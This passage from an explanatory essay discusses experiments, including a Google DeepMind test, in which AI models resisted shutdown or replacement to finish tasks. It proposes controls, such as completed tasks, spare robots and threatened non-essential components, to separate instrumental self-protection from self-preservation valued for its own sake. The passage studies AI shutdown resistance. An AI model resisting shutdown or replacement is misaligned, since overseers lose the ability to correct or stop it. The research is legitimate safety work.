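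A reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation. The reader argued that the models had worked out that a shutdown would prevent them from finishing, which is the instrumental reasoning that worries people, and that clear instructions merely outweighed it. One of the researchers replied that protecting a particular task differs from having a general tendency, instilled by training, to preserve oneself, and that the experiment gave evidence only of the former. The reader did not think this difference was important, because an agent that reasons this way about one task could do so about many.

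Both explanations treat avoiding shutdown as a means to another goal, and they disagree mostly about how dangerous this instrumental self-protection is. The strongest evidence that it is a means comes from the condition in which the task was already complete, because that condition removed the reason to resist without adding a stronger order to comply.

### Separating a means from an end

Researchers could apply several controls to embodied agents, one of which is to let the agent finish its task before it faces a threat. Suppose the workshop robot has made its last delivery and has no other work coming, and its engineers tell it that a crate is about to fall where it stands. If it protected itself only to deliver parts, it should now be indifferent. An indifferent robot might still move, so moving should have a small drawback, such as undoing one delivery. A robot that moves despite the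 drawback values something besides its deliveries. This test requires the robot to believe that no more work is coming.

The earlier test with a spare robot works while the task is still under way, if the robot trusts the spare to do the job and has a goal that counts the spare's deliveries. Google DeepMind ran a different test when it threatened to wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. It presented the newer model as a reason to resist, not as a way to get the maths problems finished. It also made the threat only with the instructions that gave shutdown priority. A closer test would keep the original instructions and tell the model that another copy would submit the answers.

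Researchers could also threaten a component that the robot does not need for its task. If the robot sorts entirely by touch, losing its camera would not reduce the number of parts it delivers. A robot that gave up deliveries to protect the camera would be treating the camera as valuable in itself, or expecting to need it later. The number of deliveries it gave up would roughly measure that value. If it would give up three parts to save the camera from certain destruction, but not four, the camera would be worth between three and four parts to it.

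Even with these controls, researchers could confuse an end with a habit. The animals that warmed themselves on the ninth day did so because the signal had always meant alcohol, and their response weakened after a few days without it. A robot that learned to avoid cranes in training might also avoid them for a while after they stopped mattering. Researchers could repeat the condition many times and let the robot keep learning from its deliveries. A habit that reduces deliveries should then fade, and so should a belief that more work is coming. A language model whose parameters stay fixed between trials would not show this fading, so its persistent response could reflect either an end or a habit.
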